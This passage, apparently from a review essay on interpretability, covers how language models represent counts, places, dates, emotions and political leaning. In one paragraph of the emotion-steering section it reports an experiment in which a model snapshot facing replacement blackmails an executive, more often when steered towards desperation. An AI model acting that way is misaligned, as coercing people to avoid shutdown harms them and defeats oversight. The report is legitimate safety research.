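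The attention result is strong evidence about how these models find the matching bracket. The depth result is less decisive because, by Jiang's argument, depth may have survived elsewhere in the activations. Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the directions for depth and distance help the attention head find the right opening bracket.

### Explaining the differences

Bassi and Tomar explain their results in terms of local computability. They argue that when the current token alone determines a quantity, the model's first layer already places it on a clean one-dimensional manifold. When the model has to combine information from several positions, as for indentation and table rows, attention heads must build a more complicated manifold. When it has to extract meaning, as for numeric magnitude, the representation is diffuse.

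However, the current token does not determine bracket depth. In "((", the same character occurs first at depth 1 and then at depth 2. As Jiang points out, depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so it depends on the whole preceding text. The current token does not determine the table column either, since every column boundary uses the same vertical bar. At the embedding layer, where an activation depends only on the current token, the mean activations for different depths can differ only because some tokens are more common at some depths. Those differences in the means could easily separate depth 0 from the rest without any counting.

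The paper also supports its account with a "twist score" for attention heads, which is one minus the correlation between the pairwise distances of the value means before and after a head's query matrix transforms them. Scores for brackets never exceeded 0.13, which the paper interprets to mean that heads read an existing manifold. For indentation, one head in Qwen3-4B reached 0.80, compared with at most 0.33 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the levels in order.

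But this score can miss what Haiku's boundary heads do. On an ideal circle, their shift along the counting curve is a pure rotation, which leaves all pairwise distances unchanged and gives a twist score of zero. A high score indicates distortion rather than rotation, so a low score does not rule out Haiku's mechanism.

### Whether order is enough

A small model from OpenAI represents the nesting depth of a list with a single number, which shows that ordered quantities do not always form tiled curves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. One of these models has to decide whether to close a flat list with one bracket or a nested list with two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and writes the result to a single entry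 of the residual stream, where a larger value means a deeper list. A second head applies a threshold to this value.

If this account is right, the model should fail on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average. Gao and colleagues confirmed that it does, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Those models may therefore also rely on an average, although we can't tell from the mistake how many dimensions they use for it. The sparse model is a special case, since its training discourages spreading a quantity over many entries. It shows that a model can represent an ordered quantity without a curve, but not how often this happens in larger models.

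Whether a representation curves may depend more on the task than on the order of the values. A model needs only one threshold to tell flat lists from nested ones, and a single direction can represent that distinction. Haiku has to compare two changing counts to break lines at any width, and it has to distinguish neighbouring values over a range of 150. Nesting depth has far fewer values and may rarely require such precision. One could test this by training identical models on the same ordered quantity, some to detect when it passes a fixed threshold and others to detect when it matches a second, varying number. If the task produces the curve, the curve should appear mainly in the second group.

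## Places and release dates, from straight axes in 2023 to bent surfaces in 2026

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to recover map coordinates and dates from the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models. They concluded that the models represent space and time linearly, along straight axes. Work from 2026 suggests that the same activations trace curves and bent surfaces, from which a linear probe can still read the coordinates.

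### A map from linear probes

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known positions in space or time. They ran each name through a model, took the residual stream at the name's last token, and trained a linear regression to predict the latitude and longitude or the date. The table gives their results for the largest model, Llama-2-70b.

| List | Names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Error | Error with group held out |
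|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

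The error for a name is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the location or date beforehand made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

The nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, hardly improved on the linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the representations are linear. But a linear probe can also recover a value perfectly from points on a parabola, so the comparison does not show that the representations of places lie on a flat surface.

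### Countries, correlations and cities in the Atlantic

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a serious objection to their own result. The model might have a separate direction for each country but no information about where the countries are. A probe could still predict latitudes well by weighting each direction by that country's average latitude, but the geography would then be in the probe, not the model. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. The error for the missing country more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5, and the probes tended to get its relative position right but its absolute position wrong. Unrelated country directions would not produce this pattern, though directions for larger regions might.

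Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well a place's country alone predicts its coordinates. A predictor that always answers with the country's average coordinates reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probe on Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 for both. Within countries, its predictions had correlations of only 0.35 and 0.23 with the true latitudes and longitudes. But when Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could linearly predict, a new probe trained on the remainder reached correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Llama therefore represents some geography within countries, but a probe for world coordinates gains little by using it.

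Much of the map can also be recovered without a transformer. Barenholtz averaged the static embeddings of the words in each place name, and a linear probe on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. The words closest to eastern places included British spellings such as "organising", while those closest to western places included the names of American universities. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached an R² of 0.79, but their median error was 2,448 kilometres, compared with 758 for Llama.

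This supports an objection that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised in *muddles about models*, soon after the original study. He argued that a correlation between activations and coordinates is not a model of the world, and pointed to similar results from simpler methods in 2009 and 2017. He also noted that the published map put many North American cities in the Atlantic. That is weaker evidence, because the regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of all places, which alone could put a little-known American town in the ocean. The computer scientist Ernest Davis added that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees whose ends do not meet. But Gurnee and Tegmark chose this scale for the probe, so it does not show how the model represents longitude.

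Marcus and Davis also doubted that a model would use such a map, but there is some evidence that models use the underlying information. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activity of one neuron in Llama-2-7b at different values, which changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. Switching off one neuron related to location made the model worse at predicting words such as "Europe", and switching off another made it worse at predicting codes for types of climate. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) intervened on spatial representations in DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, which affected both next-word prediction and a task that required geographic information.

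### How co-occurrence produces waves

If simple word statistics contain much of the map, they may also determine its shape. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the shape for word embeddings. Let P*ᵢ* be the frequency of word *i*, and P*ᵢⱼ* the frequency with which words *i* and *j* occur near each other. If the words were independent, P*ᵢⱼ* would equal P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ*. The theory uses a normalised measure of the difference,

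M*ᵢⱼ* = (P*ᵢⱼ* − P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ*) / ½(P*ᵢⱼ* + P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ*),

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance and negative for those that do so less often.

Methods such as word2vec approximately learn vectors whose inner products match M as closely as the available dimensions allow. The best match uses the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The leading principal components of the embeddings therefore follow the leading eigenvectors of M.

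Now suppose that M*ᵢⱼ* depends only on the distance between the two words' values. For the months, this means that January and March co-occur as strongly as June and August. Each row of the matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place, as in the eight-point example that explained Haiku's ripples, and the eigenvectors are again waves. If *x* runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the vector for time *x* is proportional to

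(a₁ cos π*x*, a₁ sin π*x*, a₂ cos 2π*x*, a₂ sin 2π*x*, …).

The first two entries trace a circle. The next two complete two cycles a year and bend the circle into something like the edge of a saddle.

The sizes of the waves depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. In Wikipedia, it falls roughly exponentially for both months and years. If σ is the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), the variance of the *n*th pair of waves is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²*n*²) when there are many evenly spaced values. If σ were three months, for example, a plot of the first two components would show a clean circle but only 54 percent of the variance. The waves with two cycles would account for another 17 percent, and those with three cycles for 8 percent.

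Historical years form an open range, so the shifting argument fails at the ends, where a year has neighbours on only one side. Karkada and colleagues instead solved the exponential case directly. The components are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The first has opposite signs at the two ends of the range, and the second separates both ends from the middle. Together they form a horseshoe-like curve, and faster waves add ripples to it. For places, the waves run across a map, so the representation is a bent sheet.

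In the co-occurrence theory, neighbouring values have similar vectors because of how words occur together in text. Neither superposition nor the 2025 theory of colour and date manifolds explained this similarity.

The derivation also shows that phantom oscillations need no special mechanism for producing circles or helices, because PCA finds waves whenever the similarity between points depends smoothly on their distance. The waves are a real property of the representation, but by themselves they only show that nearby values have similar vectors. A more demanding test is whether the measured co-occurrences predict the waves' frequencies and relative sizes.

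### How well the predictions fit

Karkada and colleagues made this comparison for words naming months and years, using embeddings of 25,000 words that they trained on Wikipedia and activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The predicted curves closely resembled the curves in both the embeddings and the activations. For the Wikipedia embeddings, the theory approximately predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes.

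The symmetry is only approximate. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusually large number of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2's timeline is less symmetric, with recent years lying farther apart. In Gemma, years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations because the model processes numbers one digit at a time. In word embeddings, "May" is also out of place because it is a verb as well as a month, so the researchers left it out when they computed the components. In Gemma, it is in the right place if the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

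The test for places used the 48 contiguous US states. Because they are unevenly spaced, there is no simple formula for the waves. The researchers instead built a matrix in which similarity falls exponentially with the distance between states, chose its two parameters by eye, and computed its eigenvectors. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, for example from one coast to the other. Similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings, in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma, and in Gemma 2 2B.

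This is weaker evidence than the curves for months and years because it rests on a visual comparison of maps. The researchers also discarded Gemma's first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. The state names in Gemma therefore differed most by token count, not geography, even though the prompt mentioned the state's location.

The theory strictly applies only to word embeddings. Transformers also learn from longer contexts, and some of their curves represent values that no words name. For instance, no word means "42 characters into the line", so the pattern of similarities in Haiku's counting curve must come from something other than word co-occurrence.

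### Reading a straight line from a loop

A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and this is how a linear probe can recover coordinates from a bent surface. On a closed loop where *x* runs from −1 to 1,

*x* = (2/π)(sin π*x* − ½ sin 2π*x* + ⅓ sin 3π*x* − …),

and the *n*th wave accounts for a share 6/(π²*n*²) of the variance in *x*. A probe on a plain circle could reach an R² of 0.61. With two frequencies it could reach 0.76, and with five, 0.89. Llama-2-7B's score of 0.88 for longitude is therefore compatible with a closed loop. Real places make the task easier still, because few of them lie near the 180-degree line in the Pacific, where the probe's prediction has to jump from one end of the scale to the other.

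Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that, for a concept with D dimensions, the unexplained variance shrinks roughly in proportion to *r* to the power −1/D, where *r* is the number of components the probe can use. Halving that variance takes about twice as many components for dates, which have one dimension, and four times as many for places, which have two. This may explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 probes needed far fewer of the leading components to rank names in roughly the right order than to predict the values accurately, because a rough order requires only the slow waves and exact positions also require the fast ones.

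Testing a probe on a whole continent left out of its training data is harder than testing it on a left-out country. In the continent test, Llama-2-7B's probe did worse than always guessing the average position (R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude). Barenholtz takes this as evidence against a world map in the model. But a probe could also fail this way if the model represents places on a curved surface, because weights that fit one part of the surface may not fit another.

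Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for signs that longitude closes into a loop in one of Google's text-embedding models. They defined an axis by subtracting the embeddings of places at one end of a range from those at the other, then ranked other places along it. For cities from Tokyo eastward across the Pacific to Manhattan, the ranking agreed well with the true order (Kendall's τ of 0.85). A single straight axis for longitude would put Manhattan between Tokyo and Los Angeles, so this result counts against such an axis. It does not establish a loop, because they used separate axes for three parts of the globe. Tiblias and colleagues' method could compare a line and a circle directly on the same cities.

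Feuerstein and colleagues also built axes for the dates of news articles. Each axis ordered days well between the dates used to define it but failed outside that range. A curve could also explain this failure, because the direction of later dates would keep changing, but the researchers attribute it to changes in what the news was about.

### Why the circle survives deletion

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on co-occurrences between months. In the Wikipedia statistics, they set P*ᵢⱼ* to the chance level P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ* for every pair of months, then computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the original co-occurrences, even though the edited statistics no longer directly included them.

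The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August". Neighbouring months share many of these nearby words, so their vectors are close together even if the months never appear in the same passage. This depends on the limited number of dimensions. With enough dimensions, the embeddings could reproduce the altered matrix exactly, including the deleted entries, but with only 1,000 for 25,000 words, they have to keep the patterns that many words share, including the time of year.

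In a vocabulary with N seasonal words, the largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, but the deletion changes only 12 × 12 entries, so its effect on the leading waves becomes negligible as N grows. The researchers also tried a small vocabulary of the 12 months and 10 highly seasonal words, again without the pairings between months. They recovered the right order, but failed to when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

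The experiment altered a table of statistics rather than the text. Removing every sentence that mentions two months would also remove some of the months' pairings with seasonal words, and a transformer might depend on those sentences in other ways. Karkada and colleagues cite earlier work on word analogies in which "king" and "queen" kept their usual relation after every sentence containing both was removed. Nobody appears to have removed the sentences that mention two months and then retrained a language model.

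### Concepts with no underlying scale

The theory predicts curves only where co-occurrence depends on distance along some scale. If *k* categories all co-occur equally often, their matrix has one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. All its eigenvalues are equal except the one for the constant pattern, so none of the remaining patterns is slower or stronger than the others. The categories end up equally far apart, and no order among them stands out.

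Karkada and colleagues show that each independent yes-or-no attribute, such as singular or plural, contributes a single direction. When they combined such attributes with the time of year in one model, the circle for the time of year remained in its own subspace. They have no explanation for the geometry of hierarchies.

This is a reason for curves to cluster among continuous and ordered variables regardless of what researchers choose to study. However, the scale may be one that nobody has named. If the words for professions co-occurred according to how much training the jobs require, those words should form a curve too. A researcher who thought of professions as unordered categories would not know to look for it.

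### The Manifold Probe

Probes for latitude or release year recover only the quantity the researcher chose. Modell's Manifold Probe instead starts from a set of activations *x*, each with a known value *z*, such as a release date. It searches for all the functions of *z* that a linear readout of *x* can recover, and uses them to reconstruct the manifold.

The first stage looks for a function *f* and readout weights *w* and *b* that make

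Σ (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *w*·*xᵢ* − *b*)²

as small as possible. An ordinary probe fixes *f* in advance, usually as the value itself, and learns only the weights. Here *f* can be almost any smooth function, but it must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise a function that is zero everywhere would fit perfectly. Penalties discourage large weights and functions with sharp bends. Once the probe has found the best function, it looks for the best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With fixed penalties, all of this reduces to a single eigenvalue problem. In practice, Modell lets the data set the penalties separately for each function, and alternates between two regressions, one for the weights and one for the function.

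For each function *f*, the second stage fits a regression that predicts the whole activation from *f*(*z*), which gives a direction *u*. The estimated manifold is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its *f*(*z*).

The weights *w* generally differ from the direction *u*, because *u* is the direction in which the concept moves the activation, while *w* has to filter out everything else in the activation. On the parabola, the probe would find both *t* and a function of (*t* − 5)², along with the two directions that carry them, whereas a regression on *t* would find only *t*.

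The method assumes that the value is independent of everything else the activation represents, which is not entirely true of release dates. Few hip-hop songs date from the 1950s, for example, so a direction that the probe assigns to time may partly represent genre.

### Decades and states

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 US places from the 2023 lists. For dates, the most predictable function was very close to the year itself at every layer, so the earlier linear probes had correctly identified the first component. For places, the most predictable function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. Latitude and longitude are human conventions, and there is no particular reason for training on text to favour them over, say, a contrast between the coasts and the interior. Three functions of location were much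 more predictable than the rest.

Several functions beyond the first were also predictable on held-out names, which is better evidence of extra dimensions than a PCA plot. To interpret them, Modell applied a varimax rotation, which recombines the functions so that each is close to zero for most inputs. The top five functions of time became bumps, and Modell concludes from this that the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s are approximately linearly separable. The top 32 functions of location became patches, many of which coincided with individual states.

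The decades may partly result from the number of functions used. Waves of different frequencies can combine into bumps, and more waves allow narrower bumps. Five functions and a constant can distinguish about six stretches of a 70-year range, each roughly 12 years long, so bumps about as wide as a decade could appear even if the model represents time as a smooth curve with no divisions. Repeating the rotation with ten functions would help settle this, since real decades should keep their boundaries. The separation is also far from complete, as linear readouts of the five bumps reached R² values of only 0.34 to 0.44 on held-out works.

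Borders are harder to explain this way, because nothing about a smooth map would make patches follow state lines. One possible reason is the place names. About a quarter of the entries in Gurnee and Tegmark's worldwide list came with a state or province, which they moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The US list drew partly on that one and added colleges, many of which are named after their state. Even when a name doesn't mention the state, the model may have learned from text which state the place is in. Either the names or this learned knowledge could produce a cluster for each state without any finer geography.

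Llama may represent both state labels and geography, with a cluster for each state and the clusters arranged geographically. In the 2023 study, probes trained without a given state still placed it much better than chance, and the Wikipedia embeddings arranged state names roughly as on a map. Towns near borders could show how much of the sheet is smooth. After removing every place name that includes a state's name, one could check whether a town's activation is closer to those of towns just across the border or to those of distant towns in its own state.

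### Moving along the date curve

To test whether Llama uses the date curve, Modell prompted it for the release year of each of 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. At the last token of each title, Modell added 100 times the vector for a target year between 1950 and 2020. The vector came from a three-dimensional version of the curve. Modell measured success by the probability that Llama's answer fell within two years of the target.

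The model's answers moved towards the target years. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, dropped sharply after layer 15, and had disappeared by layer 20, presumably because the model had by then moved the date to the token where it writes the answer. Steering rarely stopped the model from answering with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. Steering along the curve also worked considerably better for some target years than for others.

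This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace that contains the curve, but Modell did not compare the result with steering along a straight line. The first function is almost the year itself, so steering along its direction alone might have had much the same effect.

No one has tested the sheet of US places this way. The interventions in 2023 changed single neurons or worked on other models, and none followed the surface that the Manifold Probe found. One could move the activation for "Lake of the Ozarks" across the sheet from Missouri to Oregon and ask the model at each step which state the lake is in. If the answers passed through the states in between in order, that would be evidence that the model uses the map as well as the labels.

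## 2026: emotion and political leaning

A town's location and a song's release date are facts that anyone can look up. For emotions, the closest equivalent is a set of ratings, in which people score words such as "afraid" or "serene" on scales devised by psychologists. The two most common scales are valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to agitated. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle on the plane of these two scales, with similar emotions next to each other and opposite ones across the circle.

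### Two straight axes or a curved surface

Emotions can form a circle in a plot even if the model represents them on a flat plane. Suppose a model stores valence *v* along one direction u₁ and arousal *a* along a perpendicular direction u₂, so that each emotion sits at *v*u₁ + *a*u₂. The plane reproduces the layout of the ratings, so if the ratings of the emotion words lie on a circle, the activations will too. Neutral text belongs in the middle of this plane, whereas no day of the week belongs in the middle of the weekday circle.

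A curved surface needs at least one more direction, along which the activation is not a weighted sum of *v* and *a*. For example, the points *v*u₁ + *a*u₂ + *v*²u₃ form a trough, which has intrinsic dimension two and ambient dimension three. A researcher could detect the bend by predicting the activations linearly from *v* and *a*, then checking on held-out emotions whether *v*² predicts any of what is left over.

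In many lists of emotions, both very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions tend to be rated as arousing. The emotions therefore form a V or a parabola even if valence and arousal are two axes of a flat plane. This makes it harder to tell a second axis from a bend in the first. The two can be distinguished only by comparing emotions with similar valence but different arousal, such as serenity and excitement.

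### A circle imposed by training

Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, added a transformer block to existing models and trained it to embed texts labelled with 12 emotions. They compared three training objectives. The first pushes texts with different labels apart, whatever the labels are. The second pushes harder when the two emotions are far apart on the circumplex, a model that arranges emotions in a circle. The third gives each pair of emotions a target similarity equal to the cosine of the angle between them on that circle. The third objective therefore rewards a circular arrangement directly, and it was the only one that produced a clear circle in PCA plots of one of the models.

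The first objective pushes all labels towards equal distances and could erase an existing circle, so the lack of a circle after this training is weak evidence about what models learn by themselves. For better evidence, the researchers took the same models before this extra training and correlated the distances between emotions in each model with their distances on the circumplex. The correlation was 0.57 for mE5 and 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, both embedding models, but only 0.22 for Llama-3.2-3B, which generates text. Even these correlations may mostly reflect valence, because the circumplex distance included a large fixed penalty whenever one emotion was positive and the other negative.

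The circle also separated the emotions less well. Twelve emotions spaced evenly on a circle are only 30 degrees from their neighbours, while in a space with many dimensions all of them can be about 90 degrees apart. With an ordinary transformer block on Llama-3.2-3B, a score for how well the embeddings cluster by emotion (1 is perfect) was 0.73 under the first objective and 0.58 under the third. A model that has to distinguish many emotions would therefore benefit from not confining them to a circle.

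### Emotion vectors in Claude and in open models

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 205,200 short stories, each about a character who feels one of the emotions, without naming the emotion. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all stories for the same emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral texts vary.

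The first principal component of these vectors explained 26 percent of the variance, and the second explained 15 percent. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 set of human ratings, the first component correlated with valence and the second with arousal. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma-2-27B with no assistant training, using new stories written by Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) covers two smaller open models.

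| Model | Correlation of first component with valence | Correlation of second component with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-27B, input embeddings only | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | At most 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | At most 0.45 |

Valence is a more robust axis than arousal. In the two smaller models, arousal's correlation stayed below 0.21 when Apertus wrote the stories. In Gemma-2-27B, arousal appeared on the second component only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. When Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median correlation fell to 0.43. This may explain why Sun and colleagues, who used about 27, found no single component for arousal in three other models.

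Some of this instability comes from PCA. Gemma's second and third components account for similar shares of the variance, 13.4 and 11.6 percent, so a small change in the data can mix them. A weighted sum of the two correlated with arousal at 0.75. The model may therefore represent arousal along a straight direction that does not match any single component.

Claude's second component separates serene and nostalgic emotions from enthusiastic and outraged ones. Serenity and enthusiasm are both pleasant, so a quantity other than valence must distinguish them. If the axes were just a side effect of a bent valence scale, the second component would instead separate both ends of the scale from the middle.

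Two components capture only 41 percent of the variance in Claude's emotion vectors, so the vectors do not lie in a plane. The remaining variance does not have to come from curvature, because anything specific to individual emotions, such as the role of other people in jealousy or shame, would also add dimensions.

Much of this geometry could come from vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find it surprising, and expected that a simple embedding model might show something similar. Barenholtz confirmed this for a related result, showing that averages of static word vectors were enough to identify the emotion in stories that never name it, because such stories still use words associated with it. However, Gemma's input embeddings contain little of the arousal axis, so the model's layers seem to build most of that axis.

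Claude's emotion vectors also respond to meaning that word averages would miss. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose varied. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, than when it was 1,000 milligrams.

### What steering with emotions changes

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. They then added emotion vectors to Claude's activations while it read about an activity. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated closely with how well each vector had predicted Claude's preferences beforehand (r = 0.85).

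Adding the vectors also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one scenario, an earlier snapshot of the model acts as an email assistant and receives information that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without an added vector, the snapshot used blackmail in 22 percent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 percent of the typical activation size raised the rate to 72 percent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

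These results show that the model uses the emotion vectors, and that valence alone does not determine their effects, since the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. Arousal does not seem to explain the remaining differences. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, yet subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced blackmail while subtracting the "nervous" vector increased it. Dimensions outside the valence-arousal plane therefore seem to affect behaviour. All the interventions moved activations in straight lines, so they don't test whether the model uses any curvature.

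### A parabola, and a test of the path around it

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for curvature directly. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments that human raters had labelled using 27 emotion labels and a neutral one. They kept the activations from comments that the model classified correctly, which were only 19 percent of the total for Gemma and 14 percent for Mistral. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier to tell the activations apart and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between the two emotions.

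They turned these distances into a two-dimensional map with classical multidimensional scaling, which places points so that straight-line distances match the given ones as closely as possible. Positive and negative emotions formed the two arms of a V, with neutral near the tip. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave a similar V, with a significant match in 34 of 80 layers.

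To test whether the space is curved, Choi and Weber compared this map with one from Isomap, which measures distance through links between neighbouring points, as Modell and colleagues did for representations of calendar years. They scored how well each map preserved the original neighbours on a scale from 0 to 1. In one dimension, Isomap scored higher by a median of 0.16 in Gemma and 0.13 in Mistral, because it unrolls the V into a line, while a straight projection makes the two arms overlap. With two or more dimensions, the scores differed by less than 0.03. Choi and Weber conclude that the space is "almost Euclidean" and that flat methods remain adequate.

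The V curves with valence, but it lies in a flat plane whose second axis is arousal. The comparison with human ratings allowed only rotation and uniform scaling, so it matched one flat map to another. Isomap also unrolled the human ratings into a smooth line. The simplest explanation is that the model has two roughly straight axes and the sampled emotions form a V on them.

The choice of emotions probably sharpened the V. The labels include no word for calm, serenity or boredom, and the researchers excluded relief because the models identified too few examples of it, so few pleasant, low-arousal emotions remain to fill the space between the arms. The list of 171 emotions used for Claude includes many such emotions, and the second component separates them from the excited ones.

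Choi and Weber also report that distances through the links were up to 1.8 times the straight-line distances for most pairs in Gemma. This could happen without any curve. If all emotions were equally far apart, the path between any pair without a direct link would be at least twice the direct distance, because it would need at least two links. Gemma's emotions may be close to this arrangement. Their participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions share the variance, was about 17 for 20 emotions, and 20 equidistant categories would score 19. By this measure, the emotions look more like unordered categories than points on a smooth surface.

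The study also compared a straight path with a detour, which few studies of curved representations do. The researchers asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write one sentence while they steered it towards joy or anger. In one version, they added the direction from the starting emotion to the target. In the other, they added two directions, one from the starting emotion to neutral and one from neutral to the target, to follow the two arms of the V. Three people rated 20 sentences from each version on a scale of 1 to 10.

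| Steering | Pleasantness of the sentences | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards joy, direct | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Towards joy, through neutral | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Towards anger, direct | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Towards anger, through neutral | 1.1 | 2.4 |

If activations needed to stay near the V, the detour should have produced more coherent text. But the share of recognisable words in the angry sentences rose only slightly, from 46 to 53 percent, and most of the output was still garbled and full of swearing. This was a poor test of whether the path matters. If the two vectors are added to the same activation, later layers receive only their sum, so the path taken to reach it cannot affect the output. A better test would move the activation step by step and measure the output at each point, as the hue experiment in Llama did.

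### Emotions in a model's judgements of stories

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, compared the geometry inside a model with the geometry of its answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They also recorded the activation at the end of each sentence when the question was not included. Linear probes on these activations predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

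The researchers used the sentences that scored highest on each emotion to build two low-dimensional maps, one of the ratings and one of the activations. In each map, they measured the distances between the centres of the six emotions. The distances in one map had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the other. The distances in the ratings map also had a correlation of 0.93 with distances between human valence-arousal ratings.

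Six emotions give only 15 pairwise distances, and the main division in both maps separates happiness and surprise from the four negative emotions. That division alone could produce a high correlation, so the match is weaker evidence for arousal than for valence. The correlation between the two maps was still 0.71 for six arbitrary control concepts. We should therefore expect some agreement whenever a model's ratings depend on its activations, whatever their shape.

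The bent bands in the maps, where surprise connects happiness to the negative emotions, are not evidence of curvature. The researchers drew the maps with UMAP, which keeps neighbours together but often distorts larger distances. They also selected the most extreme sentences for each emotion, which thins out the middle of the map. The accuracy of the linear probes is compatible with both a flat and a curved representation.

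Steering gave better evidence that the relations between emotions matter. Pushing the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distances between emotions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.65. Overlapping straight directions would produce the same pattern, because moving the activation along one also moves it along its neighbours.

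### Political leaning

Political scientists also use established axes, usually an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. In language models, however, the clearest result so far is a single direction. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a linear probe, trained on 190,491 tweets, that distinguishes tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democratic members. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe reached an AUC of 0.935, where 0.5 is chance.

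A probe with two labels can return only one direction, so this result doesn't show that the model represents politics in only one dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of ratings on the social network X, describes a related problem with voting records. When parties are strongly polarised, legislators vote along party lines, and one dimension fits their votes well even if they disagree about several separate issues. Similarly, a probe could fit tweets from a polarised Congress well with one direction even if the model represents politics in several dimensions.

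*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) uses PCA to plot how Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B represent left, centre and right texts about globalisation and the economy. The three groups lie roughly in order along one main direction, and the centrist texts form a dense band at right angles to it. The paper interprets this band as uncertainty about the centre. Three groups are too few to establish a curve, because any three group centres that are not in a straight line form a triangle.

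Other studies build straight axes into their methods. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) examined how liberal and conservative personas change a model's representations of words along 33 axes. Each axis is the average difference between ten pairs of opposed words. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to find the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that best predict political leaning, with up to 90 percent accuracy. Steering 256 of these heads moved the model's answers on a two-axis political test towards the chosen ideology. This shows that the model uses political information, but not that it has two internal axes.

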